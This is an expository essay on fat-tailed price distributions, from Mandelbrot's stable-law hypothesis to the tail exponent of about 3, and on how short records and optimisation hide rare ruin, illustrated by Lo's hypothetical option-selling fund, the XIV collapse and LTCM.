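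Mandelbrot mistook weekly average prices for Sunday closing prices in the 1900–1905 data because a footnote was missing from the sheets. In a correction published in 1972, he reported that the fit had improved and that the corrected curves were almost indistinguishable from those for the 1950s.

### Distributions that keep their shape

A month's price change is the sum of about 21 daily changes. Mandelbrot wanted a model in which the sum has the same shape as its parts, as his cotton plots suggested. Statisticians call a distribution stable if adding independent draws from it changes only the centre and the scale. The normal distribution has this property. If two independent normal changes have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, their sum is normal with s² = s₁² + s₂². The French mathematician Paul Lévy described the rest of the family in 1925. Its members follow the rule

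s^α = s₁^α + s₂^α

where α lies between 0 and 2, and s can be any measure of width, such as the range that contains the middle two thirds of outcomes. At α = 2 the distribution is normal. Below 2 it has a power-law tail, and α is also the tail exponent.

Over T days, the scale grows by a factor of T^(1/α). For 21 days, the factor is 21^(1/2) = 4.6 in the normal case and 21^(1/1.7) = 6.0 at α = 1.7. Using Bachelier's rule to convert daily risk into monthly risk would therefore underestimate the width of monthly changes by about a quarter.

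There was also a theoretical reason to use stable distributions. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent changes from one distribution, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal distribution if their variance is finite. If the variance is infinite and the rescaled sums approach any distribution, it must be a stable one with α below 2. So if daily changes are independent and monthly changes have the same shape as daily ones, both must follow a stable distribution.

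A short calculation shows where the infinite variance comes from. Suppose that the chance of a loss above x is x^−α for every x from 1 upwards. The density is then αx^(−α−1), and losses up to some size M contribute

∫₁ᴹ x² · αx^(−α−1) dx = α(M^(2−α) − 1) / (2 − α)

to the average squared loss. At α = 1.7 this comes to 5.6 for M = 10, about 39 for M = 1,000 and about 350 for M = 1,000,000. It has no upper limit, because the squares grow faster than the probabilities shrink. At α = 3 the same formula gives 3(1 − 1/M), which never exceeds 3.

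If the variance were infinite, the mean-variance criterion would give every portfolio of such assets a score of minus infinity and could not choose among them. Fama (1963) concluded in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis* that the sample variance would then be "probably a meaningless measure of dispersion". He suggested measures that do not square the changes, such as the average absolute distance from the mean.

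Diversification would also work less well. Spreading money equally over N independent holdings of the same kind divides the width of the investor's return by N^(1−1/α). With 100 holdings, the width falls to 10 per cent of its original value in the normal case, but only to 15 per cent at α = 1.7 and not at all at α = 1.

### One day in a month

In Bachelier's model, even the largest daily change contributes a negligible part of the total change over a long period, but when α is below 2, it contributes an appreciable share no matter how long the period is. An unusually large monthly change then usually comes almost entirely from one or a few days.

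Mandelbrot (2001) notes in *Scaling in financial prices* that the Standard & Poor's 500 index earned 40 per cent of its return for the 1980s in ten days. This is weaker evidence against the normal distribution than it looks, because Bachelier's model also produces some concentration. With a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, the ten best of 2,500 normally distributed daily returns would add up to a gain of almost 30 per cent.

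Sudden jumps matter more to an investor trying to avoid ruin. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If price changes follow a normal distribution, a large fall consists of many small ones, so the broker can sell close to that level. In a stable market with α below 2, as Fama explained, the price may drop so fast that the broker cannot sell at intermediate prices, and the order may then fail to limit the investor's losses.

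Mandelbrot used the same point against Sidney Alexander's trading rule, which was to buy after a rise of 5 per cent and sell after a fall of 5 per cent. Alexander had assumed that a trader could deal at exactly those prices. In practice the price often jumps past them, so the trader pays more when buying and receives less when selling. When Alexander redid his calculations to allow for this, most of the profits disappeared.

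### How much rarer a doubled move is

Far out in the tail of a power law, doubling the size of a change makes it 2^α times rarer, whatever the starting size. That is about 3 times rarer at α = 1.7 and 8 times rarer at α = 3. A normal distribution has no fixed ratio, and a fall of 10 standard deviations is more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than a fall of 5.

| Distribution | Variance | Fourth moment | How many times rarer a doubled move is |
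|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.7 | infinite | infinite | 3.2 |
| α = 3 | finite | infinite | 8 |
| α = 5 | finite | finite | 32 |
| Normal | finite | finite | 4 × 10¹⁶ (from 5 to 10 sigma) |

Kurtosis depends on the fourth moment, which is infinite when α is 4 or less. Moving from α = 1.7 to α = 3 makes the variance finite, but the two power laws are still far closer to each other than to the normal distribution in how rare they make very large losses. Mandelbrot observed in 2001 that many real price charts contain changes of 10 standard deviations.

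### Large changes with known causes

Analysts often defended the normal distribution by deleting the largest price changes before fitting it. They could usually trace each of these changes to a particular event, so they treated it as an exception. Mandelbrot agreed that the remaining changes would look normal. But deleting the largest values makes any distribution look more normal, so the better fit is not evidence for the model. He also found that the records usually had no gap between the supposed outliers and the other changes, which made the cut-off arbitrary.

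Mandelbrot explained why large price changes so often have known causes. An economist can trace the causes of a change only if it is large enough to stand out from the noise. When α is below 2, a few changes will always stand out, and a careful observer will be able to explain them, even though they come from the same distribution as the small ones. Having an explanation therefore does not show that a change belongs in a separate category. Mandelbrot thought it was reasonable to reject outliers only when estimating the average drift of a price, because they have little influence on the best estimate.

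The deleted changes matter most to anyone worried about ruin. Suppose an analyst studied policy B, the steady policy that loses 200 in one run out of 10,000, and removed the accidents because their cause was known. The remaining runs would have a standard deviation of 1 and show no sign of danger. The cut-off would not be arbitrary, because there is a clear gap between accidents and ordinary runs, but removing the accidents would still be a mistake unless the analyst had good reason to think that their cause could not recur.

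### Why finance researchers turned away

Fama was an early supporter. For his doctoral dissertation he had tested the daily price changes of the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and all of them had more extreme changes than a normal distribution predicts. Three different methods gave estimates of α consistently below 2. He cautioned that researchers had tested only a limited number of price series, and he thought the theory's greatest weakness was probably that it was hard to use. Only three members of the stable family had a known formula for their density, so nobody could work out how far an estimate of α might be off.

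Mandelbrot's later account of Fama's work was less favourable to his own theory. He wrote in 2001 that Fama had found exponents close to 2, and some above 2, which the theory does not allow.

Within a few years Fama had lost interest. Fox, in *Benoit Mandelbrot and finance*, quotes him as saying that people did not take up the idea because "it's not that tractable". Paul Cootner, another leading researcher on random walks in prices, complained in 1964 that if Mandelbrot was right, "almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete", and he wanted more assurance before discarding so much earlier work. It was fair to ask for strong evidence, but the difficulty of working with a theory is not evidence about how prices behave.

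M. F. M. Osborne, a physicist who taught finance courses at Berkeley in 1972, called the idea of infinite variance "a stew of red herring and baloney". He accepted that some jumps in stock prices did not fit a normal distribution, but he thought people could ignore them for most purposes. He made a comparison with rainfall, in which a farmer who wants to know what will grow needs to know how much it rains on 99 per cent of days. The remaining days matter for other questions, such as whether a road will wash away or whether it is safe to build a house. Osborne thought people should study such rare events through their particular causes instead of through the statistics of randomness. But catastrophe exposure concerns questions like the safety of the house, so his comparison supports using the variance only for questions like the farmer's.

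A more damaging objection came from R. R. Officer, who in 1972 examined changes in the prices of securities over intervals of different lengths and found that the tails of their distribution became shorter as the interval grew. If the changes were independent and followed a stable distribution, its shape would be the same over every interval. Changes with a finite variance should behave as Officer found, because their sums approach a normal distribution. Mandelbrot later accepted that Officer had shown the 1963 model to be incomplete, but he objected to those who took this as a reason to return to Bachelier's model. Tails that get shorter need not become as thin as those of a normal distribution, and portfolio theory deals mainly with short-term changes, whose tails are fat.

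### Markets that speed up and slow down

Mandelbrot had rejected the idea that large price changes come from a second normal distribution with a larger variance, because he thought matching the data would require adding more and more such distributions. Clark (1971), in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices*, found a simple reason to mix a range of them. He supposed that a day's price change is the sum of many small changes with a finite variance, but that the number of small changes varies from day to day. Trading is slow and the price hardly moves when there is no news, but trading picks up and the price moves a lot when news upsets traders' expectations.

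If v is the amount of activity on a given day, the price change on that day is normal with a variance of vσ², where σ² is the variance per unit of activity. Over all days, with a the average of v,

variance = aσ²

kurtosis = 3(1 + Var(v)/a²)

Uneven activity thus raises the kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution, without making the variance infinite. To reach a kurtosis of 20, the standard deviation of the activity must be about 2.4 times its average.

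Clark tested this on cotton futures, using 1,000 daily price changes from 1947 to 1950 and another 1,000 from 1951 to 1955. The kurtosis was 19.5 in one sample and 20.5 in the other. He then sorted the days in each sample by trading volume into 20 groups of 50. Within most groups, the kurtosis was close enough to 3 to be consistent with a normal distribution. The variance was more than 100 times as large in the highest-volume group as in the lowest-volume group.

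Clark also compared the two theories directly, starting with equal odds on a stable distribution and on his own mixture, in which the logarithm of activity is normally distributed. The earlier sample reduced the probability of the stable distribution to about one in a million, and the later sample, taken separately, reduced it to 7 in 10,000. These figures somewhat overstate the case for Clark's theory, since they compare only two families and he had chosen the version of his mixture that fitted best. He also made a more general objection to Mandelbrot's use of the running variance. The stable distributions that best fitted Clark's samples had α of about 1.4, and with so low an α the running variance should climb steeply as the sample grows. Mandelbrot's graphs were fairly flat, which suggests a finite variance.

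Clark's model is still very far from a normal distribution. At 10 standard deviations from the mean, the curve he fitted to the earlier sample has about a ninth of the density of the best stable distribution, but about 6 × 10¹⁷ times the density of a normal distribution.

### An exponent near 3

Most later estimates of the tail exponent for stocks are above 2. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 2001 review by Cont that put it between 2 and 5, and a study from the same year by Plerou and colleagues that found 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses in five-minute returns. Estimates from other markets and for other intervals have consistently been around 3, according to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025), and economists call this regularity the universal cubic law.

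In *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied American stocks from 2003, Brazilian stocks from 2020 and cryptocurrencies from 2017, all up to 2025. They compared a pure power law with the q-Gaussian, a curve that describes small and large changes together. The power law generally fitted the most extreme changes better, but they preferred the q-Gaussian for the distribution as a whole. That preference is consistent with fat tails, because in the range they used, the q-Gaussian is Student's t-distribution in another notation and so also has a power-law tail. Returns over longer intervals came closer to a normal distribution, as Officer's results would suggest.

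None of these exponents is certain to the first decimal place. Estimating one requires deciding where the tail begins. If the threshold is too low, ordinary changes distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few observations remain. The estimate can also jump when a new extreme change arrives. Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, designed a method whose estimates move more smoothly as data come in, and applied it to the Dow Jones index. Returns on different days are also not independent, which makes the estimates less precise than they seem. In a 1996 note, Mandelbrot added that a stable distribution with α just below 2 can produce a tail plot with a slope steeper than 2. An estimate of 2.2 would therefore be weak evidence against the stable model. But many estimates cluster around 3, and Officer's finding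 that the shape changes with the interval is separate evidence against the model.

Mandelbrot himself gave up the combination of independent changes and infinite variance as a general description of prices. Like Clark's model, his later one has a market clock that speeds up and slows down, but the changes in its speed depend on one another over very long periods. The model allows any tail exponent above 1, so its variance can be finite.

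For stocks, the claim of infinite variance has not held up, and neither has the idea that daily and monthly changes have the same shape. The case against the normal distribution has survived, along with the argument against deleting outliers, which does not depend on the value of α. An exponent near 3 also makes the fourth moment infinite, so the kurtosis of a sample tends to keep growing as more data arrive, and one cannot use a known kurtosis to derive a tighter limit on extreme losses.

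Suppose a fund's positions have a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent and its leverage is ten, so a fall of 10 per cent in one day wipes out its capital. If daily returns are normal with a mean of zero, the chance of this on any given day is about 1 in 10²³. If they instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (α = 3) and have the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is about 1 in 4,800, or once in 19 years of trading on average.

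The difference remains in monthly returns. If days are independent, the middle of the monthly distribution becomes more like a bell curve. But an extremely bad month is still most likely to come from one extremely bad day, so with 21 trading days in a month, the chance of a very large monthly loss is roughly 21 times the chance of losing that much in a day. For the same t-distribution, a monthly loss of 10 monthly standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. A normal distribution again gives about 1 in 10²³.

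## How short records and optimisation hide the danger

The examples so far have used known or assumed distributions. In practice, an investor has only a record of past returns, and someone training an agent has only a set of trial runs. If ruin is rare, most such records do not include it, so the fund or policy looks steadier than it is. Choosing the fund or policy that looks steadiest makes this error much worse.

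### A thousand runs of policy B

Suppose someone uses 1,000 runs to estimate the variance of policy B, the steady policy that loses 200 in one run out of 10,000. The true variance is 5.

| Accidents in 1,000 runs | Probability | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | about 1 |
| One | 9.0% | about 41 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 81 or more |

A single accident adds 200²/1,000 = 40 to the variance measured over 1,000 runs. The estimate is unbiased, because it averages 5 over many sets of 1,000 runs, but hardly any single set gives a figure near 5. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to a tenth of the true variance takes about 640,000 runs, compared with 200 for policy A, whose returns are normal.

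A record without accidents puts an upper limit on the likely accident rate. If each run has probability p of an accident, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So n clean runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, accidents could still happen as often as once in 333 runs. At that rate, accidents that each caused a loss of 200 would add about 120 to the variance, so a measured variance of 1 is compatible with a true variance of 121. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and even then we can't learn from the record how large the loss would be.

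Financial records are usually much shorter. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers an event with a yearly probability p, which an analyst estimates from the share of years in which it happened. Over T years the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/T)

Estimating a probability of 5 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data. Estimating a probability of 1 per cent with the same relative precision would require 2,475 years. Analysts can avoid needing so much data by assuming that returns are normally distributed, but Lo objects that hedge-fund returns clearly violate that assumption.

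### Slower convergence under fat tails

Policy B at least has an accident of fixed size. When the tail exponent α is between 2 and 4, the largest observation keeps disturbing the estimate. Since the chance of a return larger than x falls like x^−α, the largest of n returns is typically of the order of n^(1/α). Its square is of the order of n^(2/α), and dividing by n gives its contribution to the average square:

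n^(2/α) / n = n^(2/α − 1)

If the tail exponent α is above 4, the fourth moment is finite and the error in the variance measured from n observations shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

| Tail exponent | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| above 4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 2.5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |
| 2.2 | n^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times as much |

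The errors are also lopsided. The squared returns have a tail exponent of α/2, which is below 2, so for long records the error follows one of the stable distributions that Mandelbrot used for cotton prices, with its long tail entirely on the high side. As the record lengthens, the chance that the measured variance is too low approaches 2/α, which is two in three at α = 3 and 80 per cent at α = 2.5. Most records therefore give a variance that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. All these figures are too optimistic for real markets because they assume independent returns.

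### Choosing the steadiest policy

Suppose a developer compares twenty policies. Ten are dangerous, like B, and have a true variance of 5. The other ten are safe, with normally distributed returns, a mean of 10 and a true variance of 4. With β = 0.1, the dangerous policies have a mean-variance score of 9.48 and the safe ones 9.60, so a developer who knew the true figures would choose a safe policy.

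Over 1,000 runs, a safe policy will usually have a measured variance between 3.6 and 4.4, while a policy like B that has had no accident will have a measured variance of about 1. A safe policy can have the lowest measured variance only if all ten dangerous policies have an accident, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16 billion.

Choosing the policy with the lowest measured variance can select a dangerous one even when dangerous policies are rare. If the developer searches through 999 safe policies and one like B, the one like B has the lowest measured variance in nine cases out of ten. A wider search makes it more likely that the pool contains such a policy, and ranking by measured variance then picks it out.

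More data helps, but slowly. Suppose the developer runs each of the twenty policies 30,000 times. A policy like B now has three accidents on average, but if it has two or fewer, its measured variance is still below 4. In 99.6 per cent of cases, this will happen to at least one of the ten policies like B. The developer would need about a million runs of each policy for a safe one to have the lowest measured variance about 95 per cent of the time.

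There is also a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten dangerous policies gets through its 30,000 runs without an accident. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean runs exclude B's accident rate with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the developer chose the policy in advance rather than because its record was clean.

Lo works out a similar effect for investors who choose among funds. He supposes that no manager has any skill, so every fund's true Sharpe ratio is zero, and that measured ratios follow a standard normal distribution. The best of five funds will then have a measured ratio of 1.16 on average, and the best of thirty will have 2.04. Most hedge-fund databases also don't keep the histories of funds that have closed, so an investor who searches them for steady returns may never see the funds that have already collapsed.

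### Selling insurance against crashes

Selling put options on a financial market is a simple way to build something like policy B. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, until a certain date. The seller receives a premium in return. If the strike price is well below the current market price, the option usually expires worthless and the seller keeps the premium. But if the market crashes and the asset's price falls below the strike price, the seller has to pay the difference.

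Lo devised a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that starts with $10 million and only sells put options on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The options have strike prices about 7 per cent below the market and expire within three months. He calculated the fund's results from actual market prices for 1992 to 1999.

| | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
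| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

Over the eight years, the fund's standard deviation was higher than the index's. Its attraction was its high return per unit of standard deviation. An investor who put 62 per cent of his money into the fund and kept the rest in cash would have matched the index's standard deviation and still earned about 2.3 per cent a month.

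In calm years, however, the fund was the steadier investment even without the cash. According to Lo's monthly figures, it had one losing month out of 48 from 1993 to 1996, a loss of 0.1 per cent. Its monthly standard deviation in those years works out at 1.6 per cent, against 2.3 per cent for the index, so its variance was about half as large. In August 1998 it lost 18.3 per cent, a return more than 12 of those standard deviations below its four-year average, and in September it lost another 16.2 per cent.

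Even this record does not contain the worst that could have happened. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike price of 360 and collected a premium of about $1.06 million. Four weeks later the options had fallen in price and the fund was $805,000 ahead, a gain of 8 per cent. If it had held the contracts until they expired in March, and the index had by then fallen 19 per cent to 312, it would have lost almost all of its $10 million. The index had fallen by about a fifth on a single day in October 1987, but Lo's test period began after that crash.

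Lo also describes a fund that holds no options but trades a stock according to a rule that reproduces the risk of having sold a put. For example, it increases its holding from about 7,000 shares to 33,000 when the price drops from $40 to $36.50. Even an investor who looked at the fund's weekly positions in 500 such stocks would find it hard to see the danger. The reports that hedge funds file with American regulators have a related problem. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) finds that portfolios with options could carry a wide range of actual risks and still produce the same report, especially if the fund had not reported its value at risk.

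Selling insurance against disasters can be sensible, and Lo points out that it is the business of catastrophe reinsurers, who insure other insurance companies. But they study the size and probability of each type of loss and hold capital to match, which an investor who looks only at the standard deviation cannot do.

### The one-day collapse of XIV

In February 2018, many small investors lost money on notes called XIV, issued by Credit Suisse. The Second Circuit (2021), an American appeals court, described the notes as gaining value when the market was calm and losing value when it was volatile. Their daily return was the opposite of the return on an index of VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. The VIX is an index of how volatile the S&P 500 is likely to be over the next month, calculated from option prices.

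On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.2 per cent, or 3.8 standard deviations, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987. XIV lost 84 per cent of its value, though Reuters' *Credit Suisse Must Face Lawsuit over U.S. ‘Volatility’ Crash* (2021) gives the loss as 96 per cent. Both figures exceed the 80 per cent loss at which the terms of the notes allowed their termination, and XIV ended soon afterwards.

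XIV had never been a steady investment. A warning published before the crash, *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows*, noted that XIV had lost 17 per cent on a day when the S&P 500 fell 1.8 per cent. If losses had grown in proportion, a 4.2 per cent fall in the index would have cost holders about 40 per cent.

They lost at least twice that because of how such products work. Suppose an inverse product has assets of 100 and has therefore sold futures worth 100. If the futures rise by 10 per cent, its assets drop to 90, but the futures it has sold are now worth 110. To match the two again, it must buy back futures worth 20. That pushes the price up further, causing another loss and requiring another purchase. Products that used leverage to bet on a rise in the VIX had to buy at the same time, because their assets had grown and they had to keep their exposure at a fixed multiple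 of those assets.

Other traders knew this and, according to the BIS, seem to have started bidding up the futures about half an hour before the stock market closed. Nearly 116,000 contracts, about a quarter of the market, traded in one minute at 16:08. CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* likewise attributes the collapse to this kind of rebalancing in a market where a few products held a large share of the contracts.

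A longer record of VIX futures would have done little to help XIV's holders, because the loss came from a feedback loop that could not have been as strong in earlier data. The market had more than tripled since 2011, to 590,000 contracts in 2017, and products like XIV had grown quickly in the few years before the crash.

### A limit that leaves the worst cases open

Estimation error is not the only way for optimisation to increase danger. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, consider an investment manager who knows every probability exactly. He maximises the expected utility of his wealth at the end of a period, but under a limit on value at risk: with a probability of at least 1 − α, his wealth must end at or above a certain floor. (In this section only, α is the probability in that limit when it appears next to a floor; elsewhere it remains the tail exponent.)

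The manager can buy protection against any outcome, but protection that pays out in a crash is expensive because everyone wants it. He meets the limit at the lowest cost by sorting outcomes into three groups. In good outcomes, he behaves much like an unconstrained manager. In moderately bad ones, he buys enough protection to end exactly at the floor. He leaves the worst outcomes, with a total probability of exactly α, unprotected because they are the most expensive to insure and the limit does not require him to insure them.

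The constrained manager pays for the protection by having less wealth than an unconstrained manager in both the good and the worst outcomes. In one example, the manager has logarithmic utility, the period is one year, the floor is 90 per cent of initial wealth and α is 1 per cent. Where the protection stops, his wealth drops from 90 per cent of its initial value to about 40 per cent. An unconstrained manager would have about 45 per cent left at that point.

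So the limit makes large losses larger. In the combinations of preferences, time periods and limits that Basak and Shapiro tried, the manager's losses in the worst outcomes were 1 to 10 per cent higher than without a limit. If the market has fallen and he is unsure of finishing above the floor, he may also invest more in shares than an unconstrained manager would, hoping to get back above it.

They suggest instead limiting the expected loss below the floor, valued at market prices, so that the size of a loss counts as well as its probability. A manager under this limit buys some protection even against the worst outcomes, and ends with more wealth in them than an unconstrained manager. Losses under the value-at-risk limit were often two to ten times as large as under the alternative, though the two were almost equal in some cases where the alternative limit was loose.

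These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on real managers. The model assumes that the manager can trade continuously and insure against any outcome at a known price, which real managers cannot do. It still shows that the problem can arise even when the estimates are accurate. Any limit that ignores what happens in the worst 1 per cent of cases gives an optimiser a reason to spend less on insuring against them.

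### Calm markets and larger positions

Many funds adjust their positions to keep volatility constant, a practice called volatility targeting. The size of the position, as a multiple of the fund's capital, is

target volatility / estimated volatility

so if the estimate is halved, the position doubles. The table shows a fund with a target of 10 per cent a year, and what it would lose if the market suddenly crashed by 30 per cent.

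| Estimated volatility | Position as a multiple of capital | Loss in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 15% of capital |
| 10% | 1 | 30% of capital |
| 5% | 2 | 60% of capital |

The fund's measured volatility stays near 10 per cent throughout, yet its loss in the crash quadruples between the top row and the bottom one. The mean-variance criterion responds even more strongly. If each unit of an asset has an expected return of μ above the cost of borrowing and a variance of v, the criterion for a position of w units is wμ − βw²v, which is highest at

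w = μ / (2βv)

Halving the estimated standard deviation therefore quadruples the position. An asset like B, with a measured variance of 1 but a true variance of 5, would get five times the position it should have.

Volatility targeting has a reasonable basis, because turbulent days tend to follow one another and recent volatility is therefore a useful guide to the next few days. A fund can reduce its position if a crisis builds over several weeks, but not if the crash happens in one jump. BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled* recounts that these funds grew during the calm years before February 2018, when share price volatility was about half its historical average. At that level, volatility targeting calls for twice the usual position. Commentators often blame such funds for worsening market falls, though it is unclear how fair this is.

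The economist Hyman Minsky argued in the 1970s that calm makes whole financial systems more fragile, because people take more risk when they see little of it. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer tested this in *Learning from History* (2018), using data from 60 countries over as many as 211 years. A typical rich country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years, so a few recent decades would have given them very little evidence. Their sample has about 3,700 observations, one for each country and year, and includes 259 banking crises.

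For every country and year, they calculated the volatility of inflation-adjusted monthly share returns. They then estimated a slowly moving trend for each country from past data alone and measured how far volatility was above or below it. They tested whether the average deviation over the previous five years helped predict the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income per person, inflation, changes in public debt, the quality of political institutions and recent crises.

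With these other factors included, unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility was one percentage point further below its trend over the five years, a crisis was 1.01 percentage points more likely. That is a large effect, since the yearly frequency of banking crises in developed countries ranged from just under 1 per cent in New Zealand to 6.6 per cent in Britain. The effect was smaller when volatility was averaged over one year (0.64 points) or ten (0.84). One suggested explanation is that calm has to last for several years before people change their behaviour, but after a very long time it no longer seems unusual.

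Danielsson and colleagues also found that, in 37 countries with credit data since the 1960s, lending grew excessively after long periods of low volatility. In 31 countries with data since the 1980s, the financial sector's leverage increased as well. Both findings fit Minsky's explanation.

The study cannot prove that calm causes crises, because something else, such as cheap credit, might both keep markets quiet and lead banks to lend too much. Crises also often strike many countries at once, so the 259 crises amount to fewer than 259 independent cases. The estimated effect of high volatility was not statistically significant, but it was too uncertain to show that it differed in size from the effect of low volatility. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat several years of low volatility as evidence that a banking system is safe. The measured volatility in those years may be accurate,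 but the danger grows because banks and investors respond to it.

### What longer records and skewness penalties can repair

Longer records help if the process that produces the returns stays the same. With a million runs of each policy, the developer in the earlier example would usually choose a safe one. Waiting is rarely practical for a market, and banks, regulations and trading methods change long before 475 years have passed. Combining records from many countries, as Danielsson and colleagues did, is faster, but it works only to the extent that the countries are alike.

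Another idea is to penalise negative skewness as well as variance. If the true figures were known, this would work well for policy B, because its average cubed deviation from the mean is about −800, while that of policy C, which has a rare windfall in place of the accident, is about +800. But in 1,000 runs of B, the measured figure is close to zero without an accident and about −8,000 with one. The penalty is useful when accidents are frequent enough to appear in the record. If B instead lost 20 in one run in 100, then 1,000 runs would contain about ten accidents, and the measured skewness would be clearly negative. For returns with a tail exponent of 3 or less, the third moment is infinite or undefined, so there is no true skewness to estimate.

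Lo's fund shows how badly measured skewness can mislead. Jorion (2012), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, treats a skewness below −1 as a reason for concern. The skewness of the fund's monthly returns was about +2.7 for 1993 to 1996, mainly because of a single gain of 10 per cent. It was still about +0.3 for all eight years, because the two terrible months of 1998 were followed by the fund's two best. A penalty on negative skewness would not have counted against the fund. Kurtosis would have given a better warning, since for the full record it exceeds that of a normal distribution by about 6, and Jorion considers an excess above 2 worrying.

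Jorion prefers to calculate risk from what a fund holds now instead of from its past returns. Anyone who knew that Lo's fund had sold 2,300 put contracts could work out what a 19 per cent fall in the index would cost, even if the fund's record contained no crash. Jorion reports that this approach captures the fund's risk effectively, but he notes that such calculations assume the positions stay fixed over the period. They would therefore miss much of the danger in Lo's other fund, which holds only ordinary shares and whose risk comes from its trading rule.

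## The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

The returns of the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) varied even less than its own risk model predicted until August 1998, when it lost 44 per cent of its capital. Fourteen banks had to rescue it the next month. LTCM had calculated its risk from its holdings, allowed for errors in its data and considered what would happen in a crisis.

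LTCM began trading in February 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led the arbitrage traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and his partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. MacKenzie (2006), in *Arbitrage*, a history of the fund that draws on interviews with its partners and rivals, reports returns to investors, after fees, of 19.9 per cent for the rest of 1994, 42.8 per cent in 1995 and 40.8 per cent in 1996. Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives*, add 17.1 per cent for 1997. At those rates, a dollar invested at the start grew to $2.82 by the end of 1997.

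In August 1997 the fund had assets of $126 billion, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital. By then it was struggling to find good new trades, and it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which left about $4 billion in capital.

### Two legs and a small gain

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices. It bought the cheaper one, borrowed and sold the more expensive one, and waited for the prices to converge. Many of its trades involved swaps, which are contracts to exchange two streams of interest on the same notional sum, usually a fixed rate for a floating one. The swap spread is the difference between the fixed rate in a swap and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity in the same currency.

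A fund that expects the spread to widen can buy the bond with borrowed money and pay the fixed rate in a swap. Suppose the bond yields 6.0 per cent, the swap's fixed rate is 6.2 per cent, its floating rate is 5.5 per cent and the loan costs 5.2 per cent. The fund then receives 6.0 + 5.5 = 11.5 per cent and pays 6.2 + 5.2 = 11.4 per cent, so it earns 0.1 per cent of the position a year while it waits.

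The two legs protect the fund from changes in interest rates. If all rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with about nine years to run loses roughly 7 per cent of its value. On a $5 billion position that is $350 million, but the swap gains about as much, because the fund keeps paying the old, lower fixed rate. The fund remains exposed to the spread, gaining about $35 million if the spread widens by 0.1 percentage points and losing the same amount if it narrows by as much.

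MacKenzie describes an actual trade of this kind, in which LTCM held a $5 billion position. Its lenders required the fund to pay about $50 million of the price itself, a portion known as the haircut. LTCM set aside another $50–75 million to cover adverse price movements. So $100–125 million of capital supported the position, a leverage of 40 to 50. The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7 per cent of the position but 28 to 35 per cent of the capital.

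The fund as a whole was less leveraged than this trade. Its leverage ratio ranged from 14 to 31 between mid-1994 and the end of 1997. In early 1998 it was about 27, the same as the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of that year.

LTCM also traded in many other markets. Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of a single oil group 60:40, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares traded about 8 per cent above the price this split implied, so LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short. It also held Italian government bonds and American mortgage securities, bet that announced mergers would go through, and sold long-dated options on share indices, which is another way to insure others against market turbulence.

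### A cautious risk model

LTCM estimated how much each position's value might vary and how closely the positions moved together, much as Markowitz had proposed. It then deliberately raised both sets of estimates. The American swap spread had a standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), but the model used 15. Correlations between positions were typically 0.1 or less over five years of data, but Meriwether told MacKenzie that the fund ran its analyses at around 0.3.

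With these margins, the model put the fund's annual volatility at 14.5 per cent. Its actual volatility was 11 per cent, and LTCM had told investors to expect 20 per cent. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, reports that LTCM expected to lose 20 per cent or more in only one year out of fifty. A case study from McGraw Hill describes the fund's equity as similar in risk to the S&P 500, despite the leverage.

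The partners knew that such statistics leave out catastrophes. They tested the portfolio against a huge stock-market crash, a devaluation in China, an Italian default and the failure of Europe's planned monetary union. They bought what amounted to insurance against the Italian default and balanced the portfolio against the failure of monetary union. They also set money aside in case lenders suddenly demanded larger haircuts, and required investors to leave their capital in the fund for at least three years. According to *TA Solution*, a set of course notes on the fund, LTCM assumed that all its types of trade were positively correlated over short periods, even when it had switched sides on a trade.

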